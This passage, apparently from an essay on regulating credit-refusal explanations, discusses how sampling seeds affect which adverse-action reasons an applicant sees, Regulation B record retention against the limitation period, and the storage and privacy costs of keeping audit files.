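Even an exact match proves only that the lender followed its own procedure. The supervisor should also test the procedure, for example by improving the named features in a sample of refused applications, as Blattner and Spiess did.

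The stability tests matter most for the last reason on the list. Suppose the fourth and fifth largest contributions to the log-odds are 0.31 from inquiries and 0.29 from account age. If each estimate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, account age will come out ahead in about 39% of runs, so which of the two the applicant sees depends largely on the seed. A hundred times as many samples would cut the standard deviation to 0.005 and the chance of a reversal to about 0.2%. A supervisor who got a different fourth reason would need the seed and the number of samples to tell whether the lender had made a mistake.

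Tests on retrained models belong in the file too, but they concern the lender's next model, not the one that refused the applicant.

Regulation B requires US lenders to keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and the notice, generally for 25 months after notifying the applicant. It does not mention reference applicants, seeds or explanation settings. Applicants have five years to sue, so if one sues in the fourth year, the lender may already have lawfully deleted the file, unless an investigation or an earlier lawsuit required it to keep the records longer.

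Storage is a minor obstacle. A lender that refuses 100,000 people a year and saves 23 contributions for each would store 2.3 million numbers in less than 20 megabytes. Old models and the software to run them are harder to preserve, but a lender has few of them compared with its applicants. The reference applicants raise a privacy problem because the lender cannot give their credit files to the person it refused. A workable answer, from the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, is to show the protected records to an authority or a court. US lenders could do the same with their supervisors by keeping all of these records for at least five years and rerunning a random sample of refusals each year, without waiting for complaints.
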